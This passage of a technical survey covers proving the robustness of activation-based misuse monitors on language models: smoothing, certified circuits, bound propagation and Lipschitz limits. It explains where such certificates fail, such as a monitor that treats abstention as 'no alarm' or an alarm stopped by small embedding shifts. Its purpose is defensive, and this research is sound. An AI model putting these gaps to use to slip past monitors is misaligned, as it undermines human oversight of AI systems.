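This is the closest precedent for certifying activations, but a similarity of 0.5 would be far too weak for a typical probe. If h has length 100 in the example monitor and b = 0, h is almost at right angles to w, and rotating it by 2.3 degrees stops the alarm, so the certificate would have to guarantee a similarity of about 0.9992. Smoothing the score w·h directly makes more sense, because most movements of h barely change the score.

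### Certifying many outputs at once

A set of features is harder to certify than one feature. If each of 100 features is on in 99% of the copies, independently of the others, all 100 are on together in only 37%, so the full set lacks a majority. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) addresses this problem for models that label every pixel of an image. Its method certifies each pixel separately and abstains on a pixel when fewer than a share τ of the copies agree on its label. Every certified pixel has the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ).

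Testing many pixels can produce many false certificates. If each test has a 0.1% chance of error, 50,000 tests could produce about 50. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. This takes little extra sampling. With τ = 0.75, if all copies agree, certifying one feature takes 25 copies and certifying 131,000 features at once takes 65.

Fischer and colleagues prove that a certified pixel's majority label stays the same after any change within the radius. They state the slightly stronger result that the pixel keeps its label, but agreement may fall from 75% to just over 50%, in which case the system abstains. An attacker could exploit this if a monitor treats abstention as "no alarm", so the deployed monitor should use the majority vote.

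*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to explanations. An attribution method scores each pixel by how much it contributed to a classification. The paper labels each pixel by whether its score is in the top K%, then certifies the label or abstains. It tests 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 noisy copies of each image. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the certified radius is 0.10.

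With attributions computed at the input of the ResNet-18 classifier, RISE certified the largest share of pixels, while several gradient-based methods certified almost none. Attributions computed at the final layer were more stable for every method. The certified share fell to zero for all methods when τ rose to 0.95, but this doesn't show that the explanations are fragile, because 100 copies are too few to certify any pixel at that threshold. If the true agreement rate were 95%, all 100 copies would still agree about 0.6% of the time, which is too often to establish a higher rate with 99.9% confidence.

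Two gradient methods had nearly every pixel certified at the final layer, but they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image and located the relevant object no better than chance. An SAE feature that is on for nearly every prompt would also be easy to certify but useless as an alarm.

### Certified Circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's neurons, or of the connections between them, that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour. To find one, they collect examples of the behaviour, score each component on them and keep the highest-scoring ones. The resulting circuit can change considerably when they swap a few examples for equivalent ones.

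*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) smooths this search by running it 1,000 times, each time deleting each example with probability p_del. A component is "certified in" if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and "certified out" if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

The radius r counts examples that someone could add, remove or replace. As with masked tokens, r changed examples can lower a component's vote by at most 1 − p_del^r. The majority holds if τ − (1 − p_del^r) is at least one half, which gives

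r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋.

With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, the radius is a single example. As with pixels, the proof guarantees that the majority decision stays the same, but a component may still move from "certified in" to abstention.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of model: ResNets and a vision transformer for images, and GPT-2 Small for text. To measure a circuit's accuracy, they switched off everything outside it. These are results for ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small:

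| Task | Share of components kept, ordinary → certified | Accuracy, ordinary → certified | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 70% → 34% | 83% → 95% | 1 of 50 images |
| Unusual photographs (ImageNet-A), same circuits | 40% → 34% | 60% → 94% | 1 of 50 images |
| Who receives the object in a sentence | 30% → 13% | 100% → 100% | 9 of 100 prompts |
| The same with longer prompts | 20% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% | 42 of 100 prompts |
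| Which year comes later | 4% → 1% | 100% → 100% | 50 of 100 prompts |

Each circuit belongs to one class and is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The complete model recognized only 7% of the unusual photographs, so some of the circuits' 94% accuracy on them may come from a bias towards their own class. Reporting only these accuracies is like reporting a monitor's recall without its false alarm rate.

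The large radii for text are also doubtful. They require deleting 99% of the examples, which leaves an average of one prompt out of 100, and none in 37% of the runs. With τ = 0.9, a component can be certified as part of the circuit only if the search also selects it with no prompts, or if the software redraws empty samples, which would change the proof. Larger datasets avoid this problem. With 1,000 images per class, the same deletion rate leaves about ten, and circuits with a radius of 59 images were still more accurate than ordinary ones.

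The certificate guarantees that choosing slightly different examples for the dataset that defines the concept wouldn't have changed the circuit. It doesn't cover edits to a prompt under monitoring, which the sender of a harmful prompt can make without changing the dataset.

### Concept detectors

Concept bottleneck models are image classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then choose a class using only those concepts. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the stability of these models with that of ordinary classifiers on generated images. They changed the images either by adding Gaussian noise to the generator's input vector or by flipping random concepts inside the generator.

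The concept models had no consistent advantage. On the bird dataset, the ordinary classifier generally had larger certified radii under Gaussian noise. On an easier dataset, both kinds of model did almost perfectly. Under deliberate attack, the concept models withstood changes to the generator's input better but were more vulnerable to changes to the concepts.

All of these certificates cover the final class, and Zhang and colleagues measured the stability of the concepts only by testing. The distance that the classifier's own concept scores moved predicted class changes better than the number of flipped concepts did. This fits the earlier results for SAEs, in which a probe's classification often stayed the same when most of the top features changed. Readable concepts therefore still need a separate certificate.

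### Applying these methods to SAE features

The most promising design combines separate votes for each feature with token masking. The developer follows the same procedure as for a smoothed probe, but counts how often each feature is on, using the same set of runs for all features. With a noise rate of 0.1 and τ = 0.005, a feature that is on in all of about 3,700 masked copies stays on when any two tokens are replaced, with 99.9% confidence for all 131,000 features together. As with a smoothed alarm, this low τ makes false alarms more likely.

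The percentile method also works with masking. Replacing one token can lower the share of copies above any given value by at most 90 percentage points. The 95th percentile after the replacement is therefore at least as high as the 5th percentile before it. This bound would certify how strongly a feature is active, which matters if a classifier uses several features.

Certified Circuits could help earlier, when the developer uses labelled malware requests to choose the alarm's features. Repeating the selection on random subsets of the requests would show which choices don't depend on a few mislabelled or planted examples. This should take little computation, because the developer can store each example's activations. With this shortcut, Anani and colleagues ran 1,000 searches in 2.4 seconds, while a single search took 1.0 second.

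The developer would probably need to retrain the SAE on masked text and then check that the feature labels still fit. The most important unknown is how often a misuse feature stays on when random tokens are masked. To certify even one token at a noise rate of 0.1, the feature must stay on in more than 90% of the masked copies. Rare features fell far short of that in the paraphrasing tests on GPT-2, and if masking disrupts them as much, they can't be certified at this noise rate.

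## Propagating bounds through the transformer

Bound propagation keeps the original monitor, unlike smoothing, which replaces it with one that runs on altered copies of the prompt. It analyzes the network that feeds the monitor, without random sampling. It starts from the set of allowed embeddings and computes lower and upper limits for every number in the first layer, then uses each layer's limits to compute the next layer's, up to the activation vector h. If the lowest probe score that the limits allow is at least t, the alarm stays on for every prompt in the perturbation set.

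### Interval bound propagation

The simplest version tracks one interval for each number. Suppose the perturbation set consists of synonym lists. For each embedding entry at each position in the prompt, the developer takes the smallest and largest values among the allowed words. At each position, these limits form a box that contains the embedding of every allowed word. The 20 boxes of the example prompt cover all 9²⁰ variants, so one pass through the network handles them all.

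The boxes also contain many points that don't correspond to any word. The proof stays sound, but the bounds are looser, and they get looser as the lists grow. If an attacker may use any of 50,000 tokens, each box has to contain the whole embedding table, and the bounds soon become useless. Bound propagation is therefore better suited to synonym lists, and smoothing to arbitrary replacements.

Each operation in the transformer needs its own rule for bounding its outputs. Each output of a linear layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, like a probe's score, so the formula for a probe's lowest score in a box also gives the output's lower limit. Choosing the opposite limit for every input gives the upper limit.

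The activation function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and never decreases, so the developer can apply it to both limits of an interval to get the new ones. GELU, which many language models use, dips to about −0.17 before it rises. If the input interval contains the point where GELU is lowest, the output's lower limit has to be that minimum.

Attention is harder to bound because each attention score is a sum of products of query and key entries, and both entries are uncertain because they depend on the text. If a query entry lies between 1 and 2 and a key entry between −1 and 3, their product lies between −2 and 6, the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints.

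Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A token's weight is lowest when its own score is at its lower limit and all the others are at their upper limits. With two tokens whose scores both lie between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The layer multiplies these weights by "value" vectors, which are also uncertain, so the product rule applies again.

Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If an entry lies between 1 and 3 after the subtraction and the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 2, the result lies between 0.5 and 30. The upper limit becomes very large when the standard deviation could be close to zero. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, avoided this by training models without the division, and these models were about as accurate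 as those with it. A developer can't remove the division from an existing language model without retraining.

### An example by hand

A small monitor with two-dimensional embeddings illustrates the whole procedure. The prompt contains the word "build", with embedding (2, 1). Its synonym list also contains "make", at (1, 0), and "assemble", at (3, 2). The network has one layer, which computes y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂ and applies ReLU to both. The probe's score is the sum of the two results, and the threshold is 1.5.

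| Quantity | Limits from intervals | True range over the box |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| x₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| y₁ = x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 |
| y₂ = x₁ + x₂ | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| ReLU(y₁) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Score, ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) | 1 to 8 | 2 to 6 |

The three words score 4, 2 and 6, so the alarm stays on for all three. But the interval calculation allows a score of 1, which is below the threshold, so the proof fails.

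Every row except the last is exact. The error arises in the final sum, which adds the lowest value of ReLU(y₁) to the lowest value of y₂. No single input gives both values, because the first requires x₂ to be at least x₁, and so at least 1, while the second requires x₂ to be 0.

Interval arithmetic generally does not track which quantities depend on the same input. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, subtracting its interval from itself gives −2 to 2, even though x − x is always 0.

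Residual connections have this structure because they add a layer's output f(x) to its input x. If x lies between −1 and 1 and f(x) = −x/2, the sum is x/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −1.5 and 1.5, three times the true width. After 20 such steps, the interval would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times too wide. This example is extreme because real layers don't all cancel part of their input, but a transformer has two residual additions per layer, so such errors have many chances to occur.

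Attention has a similar problem, because intervals don't record that the weights sum to 1. If both tokens in the softmax example have a value of exactly 10, the output must be 10, but the interval calculation gives 2.4 to 17.6.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by bounding each quantity with two linear functions of the original embeddings, one never above it and one never below it. Since the functions preserve the dependence on the inputs, x − x correctly becomes 0. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, starts from the final score and works backwards, replacing each layer's output with a linear bound in terms of that layer's input, until only the embeddings are left. The minimum of the resulting linear function over a box or ball is easy to compute exactly.

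Linear layers need no approximation. For ReLU, CROWN uses straight lines. If the input y has limits l < 0 and u > 0, then

λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, y₂ is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and only y₁ needs a bound. With λ = 1, the score is at least

(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁ ≥ 2.

The two x₂ terms cancel, so the lower bound is exact and the proof succeeds. With λ = 0, the lower bound is x₁ + x₂, whose minimum is 1, no better than the interval bound. A common rule is to set λ = 1 when the positive part of the input's range is larger than the negative part, as it is here. α-CROWN, a version that takes more computation, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to maximize the lower bound.

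Shi and colleagues extended the method to transformers. For the product of two numbers x and y with known limits, they start from the fact that x − lₓ and y − l_y can't be negative. Their product can't be negative either, and multiplying it out gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y.

This plane lies below the product everywhere in the box. The same argument with x − lₓ and u_y − y gives a plane above it. For softmax, the method bounds the exponentials with straight lines, adds them up, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and treats the division as another product.

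Every token's attention output can depend on every other token. Working backwards through these dependencies takes a number of matrices that grows with the square of the prompt length. Shi and colleagues therefore work forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest. On small models, this cut the time from 140 to 26 seconds and left the average certified radius almost unchanged, at 0.946 instead of 0.947. Working forwards everywhere took 12 seconds but reduced the radius to 0.599.

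Working backwards has another advantage for a linear probe. The developer can start from the score w·h + b without drawing a box around h, which avoids the problem of box corners that no prompt reaches.

### Branch and bound

Even the best straight lines leave some error. Branch and bound removes it by splitting a hard problem into easier ones. Take the score ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0, but a slope of either 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of only −0.5. If the verifier considers positive and negative x separately, ReLU is a plain linear function in each case. The score is x/2 in the first case and −x/2 in the second, so it is never negative, and the two cases together prove the exact bound. (Here a slope of ½ would also have worked, but in larger networks no choice of slopes may be good enough.)

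With enough splits, the method gives a definite answer for a ReLU network, but each neuron whose sign isn't settled can double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons can produce 2³⁰, or about a billion, cases, and a large network may have millions of these neurons. Verifiers avoid most of the cases because they stop splitting a case once it is proved. Still, finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds for thousands of cases at once on a GPU and can also split the other nonlinear operations in a transformer.

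### Certified training

A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training computes the bounds during training and penalizes the network when the worst result they allow is wrong, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds narrow. Interval bounds are loose, but they are popular for this purpose because they take little compute and training can adapt the network to them.

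Certified training usually reduces accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists results for image classifiers trained with a current certified method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly and was provably correct on 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Proofs can be slow even with this training. Of 60,000 attempts on six such networks, 2,994 didn't finish within 1,000 seconds.

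Certified training is awkward for an activation monitor because training the probe alone can't narrow the bounds on h, which come from the language model's layers. The developer would have to retrain the first 20 layers, which could make the model worse at other tasks. Retraining a separate copy of these layers would avoid that risk, but the monitor would then read the copy's activations instead of the model's, and the same objection applies to smoothing.

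### Early results on text

Researchers first applied interval bounds to text in 2019. Jia and colleagues, who introduced the synonym lists described earlier, used the bounds for certified training, as did *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Po-Sen Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019). The networks in both studies were small convolutional and recurrent models, without the attention layers that make transformers difficult to bound.

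A year later, Shi and colleagues verified transformers with one to three layers. They trained the models from scratch to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews and film reviews. The perturbation set was a ball around the embedding of one word, while all other words stayed fixed. To get an upper bound on the true radius, they tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and measured the distance to the closest one that changed the classification. These are the average radii for Yelp, with distances in the ordinary ℓ2 (Euclidean) sense:

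| Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear relaxation | Upper bound from trying every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With intervals, the second layer shrank the certified radius by a factor of about 1,400 and the third by another 310. With linear relaxation, the factors were only 3.2 and 2.1. The upper bound hardly changed, so the deeper models weren't obviously more fragile, and the shrinking radius mostly reflects looser proofs. However, the upper bound is based only on real words, and other points in the ball could change the classification at a shorter distance.

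The averages come from ten reviews of at most 32 words, so they are rough. On the film reviews, the radius for linear relaxation fell more slowly, from 0.454 with one layer to 0.173 with three. Certification was harder when two words could be perturbed, with an average radius of 0.035 for the three-layer Yelp model.

A small ball around a word's embedding, such as one of radius 0.072, may contain no other word. A box containing the embeddings of the word's synonyms would be more useful, but it might be too large for these methods to certify.

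Certified radii can also show which words a classifier depends on. In ten Yelp reviews, the smallest radii belonged mostly to words such as "terrible", "great" and "best", and the largest mostly to full stops and "the". For an activation monitor, the same calculation could show whether an alarm depends on the harmful part of a request or on something irrelevant, such as its punctuation.

### What a monitor saves by stopping early

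A proof about the example monitor can stop at layer 20 of 32, so it covers 37.5% fewer layers than a proof about the model's output. It also does not need to cover the final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, or the process of generating a reply.

Leaving out layers may tighten the bounds much more than it reduces computation, because errors multiply from layer to layer. If every layer doubled the looseness of the bounds, leaving out 12 layers would make them 4,096 times tighter. The same reasoning favours probes at even earlier layers. The network up to layer 3 would be about as deep as the models that Shi and colleagues verified, although far wider. But a probe there might detect little more than suspicious words.

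One-way attention, in which each token is affected only by itself and earlier tokens, also reduces the verifier's work on most language models. If an attacker can change only the 15th token of a 20-token prompt, the activations of the first 14 stay the same, and the verifier needs intervals or linear bounds only for the last six. Shi and colleagues studied models in which every token affects every other, so they couldn't use this shortcut.

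### Transformer verification in 2026

The methods have improved since 2020, but the verified transformers remain small. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out that the lower plane Shi and colleagues used to bound attention products is only one of two good choices. For x and y between −1 and 1, the earlier plane is −x − y − 1, and the alternative is x + y − 1. At x = y = 1, where the true product is 1, the earlier plane gives −3 and the alternative gives 1. At x = y = −1, where the true product is also 1, the earlier plane gives 1 and the alternative gives −3.

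Taking the higher of the two planes at every point would give a tighter bound than either plane alone, but the result is no longer a plane, and the number of linear pieces would grow exponentially through the network. Liu and colleagues rewrite the larger of two numbers p and q as p + ReLU(q − p), so they can apply the known linear bounds for ReLU, which produce a weighted mixture of the two planes. One version of their method chooses a plane with a simple rule, and the other optimizes the weights by gradient descent.

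The evaluation covered ten sentiment classifiers, with 140 problems for each. The deepest had six layers and a width of 512, or roughly 9 million parameters without the embedding table. The evaluation also used TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four layers. In each problem, one word's embedding could move within a ball defined by ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to its entries. The goal was to find the largest radius that could be certified, so the results don't include a percentage of problems verified.

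With six layers, the optimized version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the older method's, though typical gains were smaller. In a separate comparison on a three-layer model with a fixed radius, it raised the proved margin by only 0.46% on average, or 1.6% when combined with a tighter softmax bound.

The optimized version is also slow. For the six-layer models, it averaged 974 seconds per problem on film reviews and 673 seconds on Yelp, using two GPUs. Each problem covers one word, so checking 20 words one at a time would take more than five hours for film reviews. Liu and colleagues expect the method to work on larger models because it consistently takes no more than about 100 times as long as the older one, but the older method also slows down as layers are added. On film reviews, its time rose from 0.06 seconds with one layer to 11.4 seconds with six.

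Memory is another obstacle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods from large-model training that spread a network over several GPUs. The experiments used two GPUs.

The first method splits both the weights and the calculations. It cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a wide network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, however, it falls back on intervals inside the split parts, and the bounds for a six-layer network changed by more than 700 units. The second method splits only the stored weights and assembles each layer when the verifier needs it. It left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

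During branch and bound, slopes often take up most of the memory, because a verifier stores separate slopes for each neuron in each case. For one small image classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so splitting the weights saved nothing. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to split the slopes. The only transformer they tested had two layers and about 75,000 parameters. They ran ten rounds of branch and bound on it and confirmed that the bounds matched those from one GPU, but they don't report a completed proof or a running time.

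That model comes from the transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The benchmark has two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. One has two layers and the other has three, and both have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. In each of the 200 problems, the verifier has 100 seconds to determine whether the classification of a CIFAR-10 image stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, verified 123 of the 200 (61.5%).

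This share isn't a typical success rate. The designers made the set harder by leaving out images that a simple version of CROWN could already verify. They also left out images for which they found a successful attack. They replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation and trained both models to resist attacks. The models classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. The benchmark is a poor test of this claim because it has hardly any problems with a known wrong answer that would expose a faulty proof. On other benchmarks, the organizers penalized ACT for ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are therefore better evidence of what current methods can do.

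Parameter counts alone don't explain why transformers are so hard to verify. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of them allowed only one pixel to change. It also settled 20 of 21 problems about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, a group that includes vision transformers. Only five input numbers could vary in those problems. The vision transformers in the main benchmark have 3,072 varying inputs, and a 20-token prompt with synonym lists has up to 81,920, or 4,096 per token.

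Casadio and colleagues designed the benchmark closest to an activation monitor, which tests sentence classifiers. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies it, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. Each problem concerns one of the boxes around rewordings described earlier. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems within the limit of 20 seconds each, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. Checking the readout is thus practical even when it isn't linear. But these proofs start from the language model's output, so they don't show that a new rewording would produce a vector inside the box.

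### The distance to a model with 8 billion parameters

Llama-3.1-8B, a typical model of this size, has 32 layers. The table compares it with the transformers in these experiments.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | What may change | Result | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifiers, ReLU-based refinement | 6 | About 9 million, without embeddings | One word's embedding | Radius up to 3.6 times as large as before | 673–974 seconds on average |
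| Vision transformer on two GPUs | 2 | 75,000 | An image | Same bounds as on one GPU | Not reported |
| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 | 2–3 | 68,000–76,000 | All pixels, by up to 1/255 | 61.5% verified | At most 100 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, whole model | 32 | 8 billion | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, up to layer 20 | 20 | More than 4 billion | – | – | – |

The full language model has 26 more layers than the six-layer classifier and almost 900 times as many parameters. The part of the model up to a monitor at layer 20 has 14 more layers than the classifier and over 400 times as many parameters. The full model is over 100,000 times as large as the vision transformers. The classifier and vision transformers may not be the largest transformers anyone has verified, since some researchers are working on larger language models, for instance in *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026).

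Depth is probably the more serious problem, because more GPUs can make up for a lack of memory or speed but can't tighten a loose bound. On Yelp, going from two to three layers roughly halved the certified radius. If every further layer did the same, the radius at layer 20 would be about 0.0000005, and a 3.6-fold improvement would make up for fewer than two layers. This is a crude extrapolation from very small models, and a large language model's layers might behave better or worse. But no ordinary embedding table has a synonym that close to the original word, so unless the bounds loosen much more slowly with depth, the proof would cover only the original prompt.

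## Limiting the model's Lipschitz constant

A developer can train the network so that no layer can magnify a change in its input by much, instead of computing bounds for a finished network. The weights then give an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. Certifying a prompt takes little more computation than scoring it.

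### From the constant to a radius

Suppose that the layers between the embeddings and the probe have constant L. If the embeddings move by a total distance D, h moves by at most L·D. The alarm stays on if that is within the probe's own certified radius, which means

D ≤ (w·h + b − t) / (L‖w‖).

For the example monitor, the right-hand side is 4/L. If replacing a token moves its embedding by 1, covering every replacement of one token requires an L of at most 4. Replacing two tokens moves the input by √2, which lowers the limit on L to 2.83. Replacing all 20 moves it by √20, which lowers the limit to 0.89.

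A small Lipschitz constant L does not by itself give a larger certified radius. Halving every activation halves L, but it also halves the part of the score that depends on the text, so the radius stays the same. A large margin is also uninformative if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a limited constant, gives the example of an ordinary image classifier that lost a margin of 10.2 when a photograph changed by about 0.07. A classifier with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph.

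A good monitor's Lipschitz constant also can't be too small. Suppose that changing "build" to "defuse" moves an embedding by 1 and makes the example prompt harmless. The score must then fall from 6 to below 2, so the true constant must be more than 4, and no valid certificate can cover every single-word replacement. The Human Bound therefore implies a lower limit on L.

Gaussian smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed alarm rate has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base monitor. Dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) by 1/σ gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), as before. Because the noise enforces the limit, the developer doesn't have to retrain the network.

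### Why the bound grows with depth

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. The product is a sound bound but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The product is the bound for the worst case, in which each layer most magnifies the direction that the previous layer magnified most.

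Residual connections raise the bound further. If a step f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, x + f(x) can have a constant of 2. The example monitor has 20 layers with two residual additions each, so the bound would be 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. To keep L at 4, each of the 40 additions could increase a change by at most 3.5%, so each attention or feed-forward step would need a constant of about 0.035.

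### Why attention has no constant

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant to multiply. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that its rate of change has no upper limit over all possible inputs. Their argument can be illustrated with three tokens represented by the numbers 0, s and −s, where the attention score between two tokens is the product of their numbers.

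The token at 0 gives every token the same attention score, so its output is the average of the tokens, which is 0. Moving it slightly above 0 shifts its attention towards s and away from −s. The output changes faster the farther apart s and −s are, at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant holds for every input.

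One remedy is to limit the size of the inputs, which makes the constant finite. Brau and colleagues note that layer normalization, which appears to do this, has no finite constant either, because the standard deviation can approach zero. Software usually adds a small number to the denominator, which gives a finite but possibly large constant.

Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention score to the negative squared distance between a query and a key, and used the same weights to compute both. This gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant for all inputs. However, their bound on that constant under Euclidean distance grows slightly faster than the square root of the text's length. It increases about 30-fold between 20 and 2,000 tokens.

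### How developers enforce a limit

For a weight matrix, the Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector. Developers have several ways to control it during training:

- **A penalty** in the training objective pulls each matrix towards an orthogonal one, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the penalty doesn't guarantee a limit.
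- **Spectral normalization** divides the matrix by its largest singular value. This also shrinks all the smaller ones, which may carry useful information. Spectral capping lowers only the singular values above a chosen maximum.
- **Parameterization** computes the weights from unrestricted numbers through a formula that always yields an allowed matrix. For any square matrix θ, for example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal.
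- **A bounded optimizer** limits how much each training step can change the weights. Muon, a recent optimizer, makes updates whose largest singular value is at most the learning rate η. If weight decay also shrinks the matrix by a share λη at every step, growth and shrinkage balance when its norm is 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the norm can never exceed 10 if it starts below that.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for limiting the Lipschitz constant in more than 2,000 training runs. Models trained with the Muon optimizer performed as well as those trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer, and had lower Lipschitz bounds. In one pair of small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, the bound was 15.2 with Muon and spectral capping and 7,618.8 with AdamW and weight decay. The classifier with the lower bound also stayed accurate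 under stronger attacks than the other did.

Spectral normalization during training doesn't guarantee that a matrix stays within its intended limit. It usually estimates the largest singular value by an iteration that approaches the true value from below, so it may divide the matrix by too little. With two iterations, Newhouse and colleagues' matrices exceeded their intended limit by around 10%. The certificate therefore needs a true upper bound for each matrix, computed after training.

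### What image models have achieved

The strongest results come from image classifiers in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters. Its optimizer keeps the matrices orthogonal, and its activation function replaces some entries with their absolute values. Orthogonal matrices stretch all directions equally, so multiplying their constants doesn't overestimate how much they stretch an input together.

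On ImageNet, their largest model classified 57.0% of photographs correctly, and 41.2% were certified to stay correct under any change of length up to 36/255 (about 0.14). A version trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% certified for an earlier Lipschitz model. In a smaller test with 400 classes, increasing the number of layers from 8 to 64 raised the share certified at radius 1 from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers gave 26.8%. A deep network can therefore still have a useful certificate if the developer designs every layer for certification.

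But LipNeXt has no attention, because its designers found attention too hard to control. It mixes information by shifting some entries of each position's vector to neighbouring positions. A language model built this way would need many layers to connect distant words. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. They also list open mathematical questions. For instance, some networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 have been proved able to approximate every single-output function with that constant, but this has not yet been proved in general for functions with several outputs.

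### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues' transformers are the most direct evidence on language models. Their architecture differs from a standard transformer in four main ways:

- Each residual connection is a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·f(x), where N is the number of residual connections. If f has a constant of at most 1, so does the average.
- Attention divides its scores by the vector dimension d instead of √d, and divides its output by 3. This gives it a constant of at most 1 as long as the query, key and value vectors have a size of at most 1.
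- The model has no layer normalization.
- The developers divide GELU by 1.1289, its steepest slope, so that it can't magnify changes.

They measure the size of a vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its length divided by √d. The distance between two texts is the largest RMS distance at any token position. A bound in this norm covers changes to all the tokens at once, as long as no embedding moves too far. This suits substitutions from synonym lists. It is poorly suited to a few arbitrary replacements, because changing one token gives the same distance between texts as changing every token by that amount.

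The smallest experiment trained a three-layer model with about 2 million parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, the model predicted the correct character 60% of the time. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published six-layer baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not be well tuned, but the constraint did not obviously hurt performance at this scale.

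Limiting the Lipschitz constant severely reduced the accuracy of models with 145 million parameters. These models predicted the next token of internet text, which is much harder than predicting a character, so their accuracy isn't comparable with the 60% above.

| Model | Limit on each matrix | Upper bound on L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | None | None | 39.4% |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
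| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer, an earlier Lipschitz design | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |

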